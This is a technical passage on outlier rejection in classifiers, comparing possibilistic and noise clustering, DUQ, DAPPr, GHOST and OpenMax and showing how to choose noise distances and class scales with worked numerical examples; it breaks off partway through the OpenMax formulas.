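Unequal density makes the problem worse. In *Sparsity-aware Possibilistic Clustering Algorithms*, Xenaki, Koutroumbas and Rontogiannis (2015) drew 2,000 points around (0, 0) and 1,000 around (1.5, 1.5), with the same spread, and ran PCM with five starting centres. A centre that began in the smaller group drifted into the larger one, and the algorithm missed the smaller group. Each point in the larger group had only a small weight, but together they outweighed the nearer points. When the smaller group was moved to (2, 2), PCM found both groups but still placed the centres inaccurately. For this reason,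 De Cáceres and Wiser consider PCM impractical for finding vegetation types.

A classifier built from labelled data does not have this problem, because the builder fixes each centre at the class average. A poor value of η gives poor memberships but cannot merge two classes. The problem returns if the builder uses PCM to look for groups in unlabelled data, such as a pile of rejected inputs. Xenaki and colleagues discuss a workaround that starts with too many centres and removes the duplicates afterwards.

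### Comparing classes with different scales

Separate scales suit classes of unequal width, but they make it harder to compare memberships between classes.

If two classes are normal distributions centred at 0 and 4, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the builder sets each half-membership distance to three standard deviations, η is 9 for the narrow class and 36 for the wide one. An input at 1.5 then has a membership of 0.80 in the narrow class and 0.85 in the wide one. But if the classes are equally common, the input has a 59% chance of belonging to the narrow class. Membership depends on how many standard deviations the input is from each centre, but doesn't account for the narrow class's inputs being packed more densely into a smaller region. Choosing the class with the highest membership therefore gives a different answer from choosing the most probable class for every input between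 1.33 and 1.66.

The scales must also be set in the same way for every class. If √η covers 95% of one class's examples and half of another's, a membership of 0.5 marks an unusual member of the first class and a typical member of the second. An error in one scale also affects neighbouring classes, because a class with too large an η will have the highest membership for some inputs that belong to them.

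A safer design uses the memberships only to decide whether an input is an outlier, and uses an ordinary classifier to assign a class to each accepted input. The next section covers how to estimate η.

### One yes-or-no output per class

Neural networks can have independent outputs too. Shu and colleagues (2017) built *DOC*, a text classifier whose last layer applies a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to the score z of each known class. Each sigmoid learns to separate documents of its own class from those of all other known classes. At test time, the classifier rejects a document if every output is below its class's threshold, and otherwise chooses the class with the highest output.

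DOC uses thresholds much higher than the obvious choice of 0.5 and sets them by outlier detection with a Gaussian distribution (*Unseen Class Discovery in Open-world Classification*, 2018). According to *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018), these fitted thresholds reject unseen classes significantly better than 0.5 but may reduce accuracy on the known ones.

The outputs of DOC need not sum to one, so all of them can be low. But each output is the sigmoid of a score, and that score need not measure how close the input is to the class. In the running example, a simple one-versus-rest classifier might use the score 2(x − 2) for the class at 4 and its negative for the class at 0. The input at 2 then gets 0.5 for both classes. The input at 20 gets an output within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1 for the class at 4, so the classifier accepts it at any practical threshold.

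Shu and colleagues argue that the layer represents the unseen classes reasonably well because it learns to separate each class from the rest. The example suggests a limit to that argument, since the only negative examples come from other known classes. Training on them does not make the network give low outputs on the far side of a class, where there are no examples.

### Distance to a learned centre

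Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) describe in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, bases each output on a distance. The network turns an input x into a feature vector f(x), and each class c has a weight matrix W_c and a centre e_c. As *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) sets out, the output for the class is

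K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where n is the number of coordinates of the centre and σ is a length scale shared by all the classes. This is the 1996 possibilistic membership with γ = 2nσ², computed on learned features. *probly* (2026), a software library, sets n to 512 and σ to 0.1, so γ is 10.24 and the output falls to one half at a distance of 2.7. DUQ assigns the input to the class with the largest output, and the outlier score is one minus that output.

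During training, a separate yes-or-no loss for each class pushes the output for the correct class towards 1 and the others towards 0. Each centre is a moving average of its class's feature vectors. The labels prevent the centres from merging into coincident clusters, but van Amersfoort and colleagues found the opposite problem, that training pushes the centres farther apart with each batch instead of letting them settle.

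DUQ also needs the feature vector to change when the input changes. Otherwise the network could map an outlier to the features of a known class, and its distance from that class would be small. DUQ therefore adds a training penalty that keeps the outputs from being too sensitive or too insensitive to changes in the input.

This penalty may be why DUQ is hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ worked on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but did not reach reasonable accuracy on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet with a larger network. The paper suggests that the penalty was the cause and replaces it with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. After careful tuning, DUQ trained on CIFAR-100 and scored 88.7 out of 100 at detecting images of house numbers,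 compared with 89.6 for a method that fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. The spread between runs was 6.3 points for DUQ and 1.6 for the Gaussian method.

Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*. Their DUQ networks correctly classified 89% of CIFAR-10 images and 58% of CIFAR-100 images, but under 2% of photographs of 200 bird species. Accuracy that low means that training failed, so the bird results provide little evidence about whether distance-based outputs detect outliers. DUQ also trained more slowly on a set of dog photographs, taking 248 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 36 for an ordinary network.

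### What possibility theory adds

Ni and colleagues propose a method derived from possibility theory. In this theory, each option has a rating from 0, which means it is ruled out, to 1, which means nothing known counts against it. The ratings need not sum to 1, but the highest must equal 1, because one of the options must be true. The possibility of a group of options is the highest rating in the group. If nothing is known, every option is rated 1.

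PCM memberships only partly fit this scheme. For a fixed class, membership across all conceivable inputs reaches 1 at the centre, as the theory requires. But an input may have low membership in every known class. Completing the list of options requires adding "none of these" and giving it a possibility of 1 whenever no known class has a possibility of 1.

A probabilist can object that a classifier does not need a second theory of uncertainty, because the Gaussian mixture with a uniform component already gives a probability that an input is noise. A builder can use probabilities to compare the expected loss from accepting an input with the expected loss from rejecting it, but cannot do this with ratings that do not sum to one.

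The ratings can describe a range of probabilities. In Baaj and Marquis (2026), *Probabilistic Classification from Possibilistic Data*, the possibility of an event is an upper limit on its probability. The lower limit, called its necessity, is one minus the possibility that the event does not happen. If two classes have possibilities of 1 and 0.4, the probability of the first lies between 0.6 and 1 and that of the second between 0 and 0.4. Complete ignorance allows the full range from 0 to 1, whereas a single probability of one half could describe either ignorance or a coin known to be fair.

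The reply answers the objection only if the limits are correct. Read as limits, the memberships of the input at 20 would put the probability of "none of these" at 0.97 or more. But nothing in the PCM formula makes its memberships valid limits. They depend on η and m, so a builder who needs probabilities still has to check them against labelled data. Even correct limits may leave a range of expected losses too wide to decide whether to reject the input.

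### From plausible networks to plausible predictions

Ni and colleagues' method, Dirichlet-approximated possibilistic posterior predictions (DAPPr), assigns possibilities to predictions instead of classes, where a prediction is a list of class probabilities that sum to one. Only predictions close to the right answer should have high possibility when the input is familiar, but many different ones should when it is an outlier. An outlier therefore shows up as a broad possibility function instead of the low memberships of PCM.

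The construction starts with the network's parameters θ. If L(θ) is the total loss on the training data and L_min is the lowest loss that any parameters achieve, the possibility of θ is

π(θ) = exp(−(L(θ) − L_min))

The best-fitting parameters θ have a possibility π(θ) of 1. For an input x, the possibility of a prediction p is the highest π(θ) among all parameters that make the network predict p. Far from the training data, networks that fit equally well can make very different predictions, and each gets a high possibility.

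A Bayesian method would average over the parameters instead of taking the best ones, and for a large network that average is too expensive to compute exactly. Searching for the best parameters for every p is also too expensive, so DAPPr trains a network to output an approximation. For K classes, the network outputs K positive numbers α₁ to α_K, with sum α₀, and they define the Dirichlet possibility function

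g(p) = α₀^α₀ Πₖ (pₖ/αₖ)^αₖ

The possibility function has a maximum of 1 at p = α/α₀ and becomes narrower as α₀ grows. For example, with two classes, the prediction (0.9, 0.1) has a possibility of 0.13 when α = (2, 2) and about 10⁻⁹ when α = (20, 20).

Training this function requires a target. Ni and colleagues assume that a large network can give any prediction for a single training example without fitting the others worse. The possibility of a prediction p then depends only on the loss on that example, and with cross-entropy it equals the probability that p gives to the correct label. To check the assumption, they retrained a CIFAR-100 network with a random label on one example at a time. The total loss on the other examples was about 320 and changed by about 0.25.

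At each step, training finds the prediction whose possibility most exceeds its target, as a ratio, and lowers the possibility there. That prediction has a simple formula,

p̃ = (α − y) / (α₀ − 1)

where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For example, if α = (3, 2) and the first class is correct, p̃ is (0.5, 0.5). The function rates this prediction at 0.90, but its target is 0.5. The loss also includes a regulariser, λ times the sum of αₖ² over the wrong classes, which keeps those values small.

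After training, DAPPr predicts the class with the largest αₖ. It measures ambiguity as one minus the largest αₖ/α₀ and uses K/α₀ as the outlier score. Like PCM, it gives separate scores for ambiguity and unfamiliarity, although its class probabilities still sum to one.

The derivation does not guarantee a high outlier score for unfamiliar inputs. The target comes from the correct label, so it exists only for training examples, and the loss does not require α₀ to be small for other inputs. In a ReLU network, the class scores change linearly far from the data, and each αₖ grows with its score. Unless every score falls, α₀ therefore grows without limit and the outlier score tends to 0, as if the input were familiar.

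The network also cannot represent complete ignorance, because the formula for p̃ requires every αₖ to be above 1. With 100 classes and every αₖ close to 1, the function gives a rating of about 10⁻²⁸ to a prediction of 50.5% for one class and 0.5% for each of the others. Under complete ignorance, the rating would be 1. K/α₀ can still rank the inputs, but the function does not describe what is known about an outlier.

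### How well DAPPr detects outliers

The closest alternative to DAPPr is evidential deep learning (EDL), which also outputs K Dirichlet parameters and uses K/α₀ as its score, but treats the Dirichlet function as a probability distribution. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) proves that, under a standard EDL loss, the network learns nothing from a training example if it assigns no evidence to any class. One EDL model reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while DAPPr reached 71%, so DAPPr's training did not stall in this way.

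Ni and colleagues compared DAPPr with two improved versions of EDL, R-EDL and F-EDL, and with an ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) on a scale of 0 to 100, with known-class inputs as the positives. Random scores would give an AUPR equal to the percentage of known-class inputs in the test set, so results with different outlier sets are not comparable.

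| Known classes | Outliers | DAPPr | R-EDL | F-EDL | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 91.7 | 85.0 | 91.2 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 73.3 | 61.8 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 79.1 | 69.8 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Bird species | ImageNet-O | 89.5 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 89.0 |
| Bird species | Textures | 67.8 | 67.8 | 67.7 | 71.3 |
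| Bird species | Scenes | 59.4 | 55.7 | 37.8 | 47.2 |
| Dog breeds | ImageNet-O | 95.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| Dog breeds | Textures | 82.4 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 85.8 |
| Dog breeds | Scenes | 78.8 | 78.7 | 70.7 | 75.9 |

DAPPr does about as well as the better of the two EDL versions in most rows. Its clearest lead is on birds against scenes, but F-EDL beats it in both CIFAR-100 rows. The ensemble scores higher than DAPPr in six of the ten rows, but it requires training and running several networks, ten of them in the bird and dog tests. DAPPr takes almost the same time and memory as an ordinary network.

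The regulariser accounts for much of the result. Without it, the average over the three outlier sets falls from 72.2 to 53.7 for birds and from 85.5 to 73.0 for dogs. An ordinary softmax network, scored by how evenly it spreads its probabilities, averages 62.4 and 80.9, so the loss that follows from the possibilistic target does worse than softmax until the regulariser is added. Ni and colleagues justify the regulariser by a principle of possibility theory, that plausibility should not exceed what the evidence supports, but the regulariser does not follow from the target. The scores are therefore stronger evidence for the complete method than for the theory behind it.

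They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model, on one set of multiple-choice questions and tested whether it could detect questions from three others. DAPPr reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for ordinary training. These questions are OOD, but unlike outliers that have no right answer, each has a correct option. A classifier that detects them well would therefore reject questions it might have answered correctly.

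The experiments do not set a rejection threshold or report FPR95, so they do not show how many outliers DAPPr would accept in use. They also omit the nearest-centre distance, the simple baseline of Kvinge and colleagues. All the image tests use public benchmarks, and the bird and dog classifiers label only 56% and 62% of known images correctly. The outliers for the bird classifier are textures, scenes and assorted objects, and no test holds back some bird species to see whether the classifier rejects them.

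## Choosing the noise distance and the class scales

Noise clustering requires a noise distance δ, and PCM requires a scale η for each class. Most published rules for choosing these values come from clustering, where the data have no labels and may already contain outliers. A builder with labelled examples can usually choose better values, but software packages apply the clustering rules by default.

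Suppose one class is centred at 0, with training data −1, 0 and 1, and another is centred at 4, with training data 3, 4 and 5. The centres stay fixed, so the rules differ only in the δ they give.

### Averages over all the centres

Rehm and colleagues give the original rule, from Davé, as

δ² = λ · Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ² / (nc)

where n is the number of inputs, c the number of classes and λ a multiplier that the builder chooses. The twelve squared distances in the example sum to 104, so λ = 1 gives δ = 2.94.

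This average includes the distance from each input to classes it does not belong to, so δ grows as the classes get further apart. Adding a third class centred at 40, with inputs at 39, 40 and 41, raises δ to 25.5 although the data contain no outlier. The classifier would then accept an input at 20, which is 16 from the nearest centre.

Using several centres for one large group causes a related problem. Each input gets closer to its nearest centre, but its average distance to all the centres hardly falls. Rehm and colleagues tested this on 45 points: two groups of 20 and five outliers. With two centres, the average rule missed two outliers that their method found, and with four centres the average rule found no outliers.

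Common software uses variants of this rule. In the R package fclust, the function documented in *Fuzzy k-means with noise cluster* by Giordani, Ferraro and Serafini sets δ by default to the average plain distance between inputs and centres, which is 2.33 here. *FKM.med.noise*, the version that uses actual data points as centres, has the same kind of default. *The MATLAB Toolbox SciXMiner* (2017) offers either the mean distance or the median multiplied by a factor. With a factor of 1, the median gives 2.00. Other methods leave the choice to the user. For example, *A Generalized Sparse Fuzzy Clustering Framework with Automated Cluster Cardinality Estimation Ability* (2026) uses a constant threshold that the user sets.

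### Volume and the share of noise

Rehm and colleagues base δ on the volume of the region that holds the data. They divide this volume equally among the classes, find the radius r of a ball whose volume equals one class's share, and set δ = αr. They recommend α = 1.5, partly because a ball with the same volume as a box does not reach the box's corners. In the example, the data span 6 units, so each class gets an interval of length 3, which gives r = 1.5 and δ = 2.25.

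On the 45 points, this rule found the same outliers with four centres as with two. But it relies on classes of similar size that fill the region, and empty space between them inflates δ. In high dimensions, δ also depends little on the number of classes, because r is proportional to c^(−1/D) in D dimensions. With 100 features, increasing the number of classes from 2 to 1,000 in the same region reduces δ by only 6%.

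A rule by Klawonn (2004), which Rehm and colleagues cite, fixes the share of the data that counts as noise, so the builder has to know that share. An estimate that is too high makes the classifier reject genuine members, and one that is too low leaves outliers in the classes. Even the correct share may not determine a single δ. For example, with an extra point at 20 and a noise share of one in seven, any δ from 1 up to just below 16 satisfies the rule.

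Cimino and colleagues look instead for a sudden change in the share of noise. They start with δ² equal to the average squared distance of the inputs from their overall mean, then repeatedly halve it and run the clustering again. The share stays low while only outliers lie beyond δ, and jumps when δ starts to cut into the classes. To find this elbow automatically, they write δ² as λ times its starting value, fit the curve p = qλ^(−s) to the noise share p, and choose the λ at which the slope is −1:

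λ = (sq)^(1/(s+1))

The method classified every point correctly in the synthetic data with three clusters. When six random outliers were added to the 150 flowers of the Iris data, it assigned all six to the noise cluster. *Quantile-based fuzzy C-means clustering of multivariate time series* (2021) and *Robust fuzzy clustering for high-dimensional multivariate time series with outlier detection* use the elbow to choose λ in Davé's rule, so that a smaller λ compensates for an inflated average.

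In the example, the classifier assigns no points to noise at δ = 1.08, but it assigns two thirds of them at the next step, δ = 0.76. Choosing 1.08 puts the boundary just outside the training points, so the classifier would reject a new member of the class at −1.2. The elbow also depends on classes being denser than the outliers. A tight group of outliers, such as a class missing from training, produces its own jump, and a builder who stops before that jump accepts the whole group.

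### A quantile of held-out distances

A builder with labelled data can choose δ more directly. The builder sets aside some labelled examples, measures each one's distance to the centre of its correct class, and sets δ to a high quantile of these distances, such as the 95th percentile. With that choice, about 95% of new inputs from known classes should lie within δ of the centre of their class.

The examples must be held out because a class centre is closer to the examples that produced it than to new ones. If the centre is the average of n examples, the mean squared distance of new class members from it is (n + 1)/(n − 1) times that of the n examples. This ratio is 2 for three examples and 1.02 for 100. Training a neural network can increase the difference by pulling the training examples closer together than new ones.

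The quantile rule uses no information about outliers, so it cannot show how many of them lie within δ. It also depends on deployed inputs resembling the held-out ones. If a new camera increases every distance, the classifier will reject more than 5% of known-class inputs.

The table gives δ for each rule, first on the six points and then with an unlabelled point added at 20. For the quantile rule, we assume that held-out distances match those of the six points.

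| Rule | Six points | With a point at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance, λ = 1 | 2.94 | 7.37 |
| Hypervolume, α = 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.88 |
| Average plain distance | 2.33 | 4.57 |
| Median distance, factor 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Last step before the elbow | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 95% quantile, correct centre | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### How contaminated training data hide outliers

The point at 20 contributes 656 of the 760 units in the new sum of squared distances, so it largely determines δ under Davé's rule. It also widens the region in the hypervolume rule from 6 units to 21. Under both rules, the outlier increases the noise distance, which is meant to exclude outliers.

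A new input at 10 is 6 from the nearest centre. With δ = 2.94 and m = 2, its noise membership is 0.75. With δ = 7.37, its noise membership falls to 0.33 and its membership in the class at 4 is 0.49, so the classifier accepts it. The known outlier at 20 still goes to noise because it is more than 7.37 from both centres. A builder who checks only that outlier would therefore not notice that the larger δ makes the classifier accept the input at 10.

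Removing noise points and recalculating δ can help. If the training data contain extra points at 10 and 20, Davé's rule gives δ = 7.48, which rejects the point at 20 but accepts the one at 10. Removing the point at 20 lowers δ to 4.14, which rejects the point at 10 as well. Removing that point returns δ to 2.94. The procedure fails if the first δ is too large to reject any points, as happens in this example with 21 training points at 20.

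For the hypervolume rule, Rehm and colleagues suggest dividing the region into boxes to measure the volume more closely. Dividing the range from −1 to 20 into six equal intervals and counting only the three that contain data reduces δ from 7.88 to 3.94.

Outliers with no class label do not affect the quantile rule's result, and a few wrong labels change it only slightly. If 1% of the held-out examples are mislabelled distant outliers, the 95th percentile of all the distances is about the 96th percentile of the distances for correctly labelled examples.

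### Estimating the class scale

PCM users commonly run FCM first and use its memberships u to estimate each class's scale:

η = K · Σⱼ uⱼ^m dⱼ² / Σⱼ uⱼ^m

The multiplier K is usually 1. Xenaki and colleagues observe that the right K depends on the data and that no general guide exists for choosing it. With labeled data, a builder can give weight 1 to members of the class and 0 to everything else, so η is K times the mean squared distance within the class.

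For the six training points, K = 1 gives η = 0.67. With m = 2, points at distance 1 have a membership of 1/(1 + 1/0.67) = 0.40. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore reject four of the six points that defined the classes.

Larger classes have the same problem, because K = 1 sets the half-membership distance to the root mean square distance from the centre, and many members of any ordinary class are farther away than that. The table shows the effect for a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction.

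| Dimensions | Members below 0.5 when K = 1 | K that keeps 95% above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 3.84 |
| 2 | 37% | 3.00 |
| 10 | 44% | 1.83 |
| 100 | 48% | 1.24 |

Setting K = 1 is more reasonable in clustering than in classification, because in clustering η only controls how much each input influences a centre. For a classifier, the builder can skip K and set η to a chosen quantile of the squared distances for held-out data in each class. A membership of one half then corresponds to the same quantile in every class.

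Contamination affects η even more than δ when the weights come from FCM. The unlabelled point at 20 has an FCM membership of 0.61 in the class at 4 and raises that class's η from 0.68 to 31.1. Xenaki and colleagues mention an alternative from the original 1993 method, which is to average the squared distances only over inputs whose membership exceeds a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.7 excludes the point at 20, and η is then 0.67 whether or not the data include that point.

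Labels prevent this error only if they are correct. If someone labels the point at 20 as a member of the class at 4, and the centre stays at 4, the mean squared distance gives η = 64.5. The training points at −1 and 1 then have memberships of 0.72 and 0.88 in the class at 4 but only 0.40 in their own, so one wrong label is enough to make both points fit the wrong class better. The median squared distance for the class at 4 is 1 with or without the error.

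### What the fuzziness exponent can and cannot fix

Changing m does not change the distance at which PCM membership reaches one half, so it cannot make up for a scale that is too small. With η = 0.67, the members at distance 1 have a membership of 0.02 at m = 1.1, 0.31 at m = 1.5 and 0.45 at m = 3.

The fclust functions default to m = 2, or 1.5 when data points serve as centres. *Exploring Fuzzy Local Spatial Information Algorithms for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2021) describes a search for the best m between 1.1 and 3 on a satellite image with six types of land cover. The best m changed with the number of classes, so a value chosen for one list of classes may not suit a longer one.

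The same study tested classifiers on classes they had not learned. The researchers trained them on sand, water and wheat, and left out grassland and two types of forest. PCM versions that also used neighbouring pixels estimated the land cover with smaller errors than the FCM versions. When the training data included all six classes, the FCM versions did better. Independent memberships therefore improved accuracy only when there were unknown classes.

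### Why distances concentrate

Many features can make memberships almost uninformative. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 1 in each of D independent features. A member's squared distance from the class centre is a sum of D terms that each average 1, so it averages D, with a standard deviation of √(2D). With 100 features the squared distance is about 100 ± 14, and with 10,000 it is about 10,000 ± 141. Almost every member is therefore nearly the same distance from the centre, and none is close to it.

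Now suppose the outliers come from another class with the same spread, whose centre is 10 away. Their squared distance from the known class's centre averages D + 100. The table gives typical PCM memberships with m = 2 and η = D, and the AUROC for squared distance, using a normal approximation.

| Features | Squared distance, known | Squared distance, outlier | Membership, known | Membership, outlier | AUROC |
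|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The two centres are equally far apart in every row. The extra features add only variation within the classes, which eventually obscures the difference between the classes.

With 1,000 features, the outliers are still fairly easy to separate, but memberships of 0.48 and 0.50 look almost the same. Reducing m to 1.1 lowers the typical outlier's membership to 0.28. This makes a cut-off easier to choose but leaves the AUROC at 0.93, because m does not change the order of the inputs. With 10,000 features, the information itself is weak, so only better features or a better distance can help.

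FCM memberships also become more equal across classes as the number of features grows. If both classes are known, a typical member of either has a membership of 0.67 in its own class with 100 features and 0.52 with 1,000, so the classifier will treat ordinary members as ambiguous.

Concentration depends on how many features vary independently, so a long feature vector is not always a problem. If 1,000 features rise and fall together, the squared distance has the same relative spread as it would with one feature.

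### Scales that adapt during clustering

Ordinary PCM estimates the scales once and keeps them fixed. When a narrow class lies beside a wide one with many members, those members inflate the narrow class's scale, and its centre can drift into the wide class. Xenaki and colleagues designed adaptive possibilistic c-means (APCM) to prevent this.

APCM uses the membership exp(−d²/γ) and recalculates γ at every step. It groups the inputs by their highest membership and finds the average distance sᵢ of each group from its own mean. The new value is

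γᵢ = s₀sᵢ / a

where s₀ is the smallest average distance at the start and a is a parameter that the user chooses. APCM starts with more centres than it needs and deletes any centre for which no input has its highest membership.

A class twice as wide gets twice the γ, whereas using the mean squared distance would give it four times the γ. This keeps the centre of a narrow class from drifting, but it makes the scales poor limits for accepting inputs. For two normal classes on a line, with average distances of 1 and 2 from their centres and s₀/a set to 1, a cut-off of one half rejects 51% of the narrow class and 64% of the wide one. A builder who uses APCM to find groups should estimate new scales before using those groups for classification.

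The right value of the parameter a depends on the number of starting centres. Xenaki and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of 50 points on a line, centred at 28 and 67. With three starting centres, the algorithm found both groups when a was 1 or 2, but a value of 0.05 pulled the centres towards the mean of all the data. With ten starting centres, 0.05 worked, while 1 and 2 produced many false centres.

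Hou, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *PCM and APCM Revisited*, treat the scale itself as uncertain. They write the membership as exp(−d²/v²), where v is called the bandwidth. If v₀ is its estimate and σᵥ expresses the uncertainty, they replace v₀ for an input at distance d by

v = ½v₀ + ½√(v₀² + 4σᵥd)

The correction is small near the centre and grows with distance. With v₀ = 1 and σᵥ = 0.5, it raises membership from 0.78 to 0.84 at a distance of 0.5, and from 0.0001 to 0.07 at a distance of 3. Far from the centre, the corrected membership falls roughly as exp(−d/σᵥ), much more slowly than without the correction. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the classifier more likely to accept distant inputs.

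Hou and colleagues let the user choose σᵥ and add a second parameter for how much neighbouring classes interfere with one another. A builder could set σᵥ from the number of examples, since a standard deviation estimated from n normally distributed values has a relative error of roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is about 50% for three examples and 5% for 200.

### Fitting each class on network features

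*GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) gives each class its own spread in every feature. Its Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique works on an already trained network, using the feature vector φ that the network computes just before the class scores.

For each class k, GHOST takes the training examples that the network classifies correctly, and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature. For a new input, it finds the class with the highest score z and adds up the deviations from that class's means:

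s = Σ_d |φ_d − μ_d| / σ_d

The final score is z/s, and the classifier rejects inputs whose score is below a threshold. Suppose a class has two features with means of 5 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Inputs at (6, 1.1) and (5, 2) are almost equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but s is 2 for the first and 10 for the second. If both have a class score z of 12, their final scores are 6 and 1.2.

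GHOST does not require choosing η, K or m, but it still needs a rejection threshold. Dividing by s does not guarantee that distant inputs score near zero. The class score z is a linear function of the features, so if all the features grow together, z and s grow in proportion and their ratio levels off. If z is negative, a larger s raises the final score.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested GHOST with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known classes. Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then FPR95, for MAE-H, a large image network. The nearest-neighbours method scores an image by its distance to the closest training images in feature space.

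| Outliers | GHOST | Largest softmax output | Largest class score | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, easy | 0.84 / 58% | 0.80 / 65% | 0.75 / 63% | 0.86 / 52% |
| ImageNet-21K, hard | 0.81 / 62% | 0.75 / 75% | 0.71 / 74% | 0.70 / 80% |
| NINCO | 0.91 / 47% | 0.83 / 65% | 0.79 / 62% | 0.84 / 64% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.95 / 26% | 0.87 / 52% | 0.82 / 49% | 0.94 / 30% |

The two ImageNet-21K sets contain other ImageNet classes, chosen by how similar they are in meaning to the known classes. NINCO was built to exclude objects from the known classes. GHOST performs best on three of the four sets, but at the FPR95 threshold it still accepts 26% to 62% of the outliers.

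The comparison between GHOST and nearest neighbours is less clear than the table suggests. GHOST has the lower FPR95 in six of eight comparisons across MAE-H and a second network, but Rabinowitz and colleagues report a statistical test in which it is slightly worse on that measure. With DenseNet-121, an older network, GHOST did no better than simple scores on some sets. On the easy ImageNet-21K set, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.79 for the largest class score.

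Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that the features of DenseNet-121 fit the Gaussian assumption less well than those of MAE-H. When they tested every combination of class and feature, they rejected normality for 8.3% of them on DenseNet-121 and 2.8% on MAE-H. They consider the MAE-H figure consistent with 95% confidence. But their correction for multiple tests should leave only a 5% chance of even one false rejection, and 2.8% of 1.28 million tests is about 36,000 rejections. Normality also does not predict well how much GHOST helps. Swin-T had the fewest rejections, at 0.6%, but GHOST's lead over softmax was smaller there than on MAE-H. GHOST's results are better evidence for scaling each feature by class than for the claim that the features are Gaussian.

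### Uneven treatment of classes

A single threshold can affect classes very differently. To measure this, Rabinowitz and colleagues set each method's threshold to accept 10% of the outliers, then found the share of each known class's images that the classifier both accepted and labelled correctly. Dividing the standard deviation of these shares by their mean gives the coefficient of variation, which is zero when the shares are all equal.

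| Outliers | GHOST | Largest softmax output | Largest class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, easy | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-21K, hard | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| NINCO | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

GHOST performs more evenly across classes on all four sets, and it also did so on DenseNet-121, where its overall detection was weaker. With softmax, the classes that were already hardest to recognise lost accuracy fastest as the threshold became stricter. Part of GHOST's advantage may come from its higher average, which lowers the coefficient even if the differences between classes stay the same.

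A shared δ carries the same risk for unusually wide classes, so a builder should calculate the rejection rate for each class as well as the average.

### A procedure for setting the scales

For a classifier with labelled data, the evidence favours measuring distances on held-out examples over using the defaults from clustering. The choices depend on one another, so a builder should make them in order.

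1. Choose the feature space. Held-out members should be much closer to their own centre than to the others. Remove features that vary within classes but do not help to separate them, because they hide outliers when there are many of them.

2. Choose the distance. If features have different units or spreads, divide each by its standard deviation within the classes. With enough examples, estimate a separate standard deviation for each class, as GHOST does. With only a few, combine the classes to estimate one value per feature.

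3. Choose m. A value of 2 is a reasonable start. With fixed centres, m needs tuning only if the system uses the memberships for more than choosing the largest one or applying a cut-off of one half in PCM.

4. Choose shared or separate scales. Start with one δ or η from the pooled held-out distances and compare rejection rates across classes. If they differ clearly, use separate scales for classes with enough examples. A 95% quantile from 20 examples depends almost entirely on the largest one or two, so small classes should keep the shared scale.

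5. Check the result on held-out classes. Remove one or more known classes from the training data, repeat the previous steps, and measure how many of their members the classifier accepts. If a network supplies the features, train it without those classes too, since otherwise it has already learned to separate them.

In the running example, leaving out the class at 4 exposes problems with Davé's rule. With clean data, the rule gives δ = 0.82 for the remaining class. It rejects the missing class's members at 3, 4 and 5, but it also rejects the remaining class's own members at −1 and 1. With the point at 20 still in the training data, the rule gives δ = 10.0 and accepts all three members of the missing class. A quantile of 1.00 rejects all three and keeps every member of the known class.

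Real held-out classes will rarely separate so cleanly, and the final accept-or-reject cut-off also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the builder changes the features or scales after seeing these results, the final test must use classes that did not inform those changes.

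## Training a neural network with an outlier class

With a noise distance or a class scale, the builder draws a boundary around the known classes at a chosen distance. The builder of a neural network can instead use an outlier class, and either compute its output from examples of the known classes alone or train it on examples that belong to none of them.

### OpenMax, an outlier output without training outliers

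Bendale and Boult (2016) introduced OpenMax in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. It adds an "unknown" output to a network that has already finished training:

1. For each known class k, average the class scores of the training examples that the network classifies correctly. The result is a mean vector of K scores.
2. Measure the distance of each of these examples from the mean vector, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. Its distribution function, F(d) = 1 − exp(−(d/λ)^κ), rises from 0 to 1 as a distance becomes extreme for the class.
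3. For a new input, move part of each leading class's score to the unknown output, then apply softmax to all K + 1 scores.

If zₖ is the score of class k and dₖ is the input's distance from that class's mean vector, the new scores are

z′ₖ = zₖ (1 − rₖFₖ(dₖ)) and z_unknown = Σₖ rₖFₖ(dₖ) zₖ

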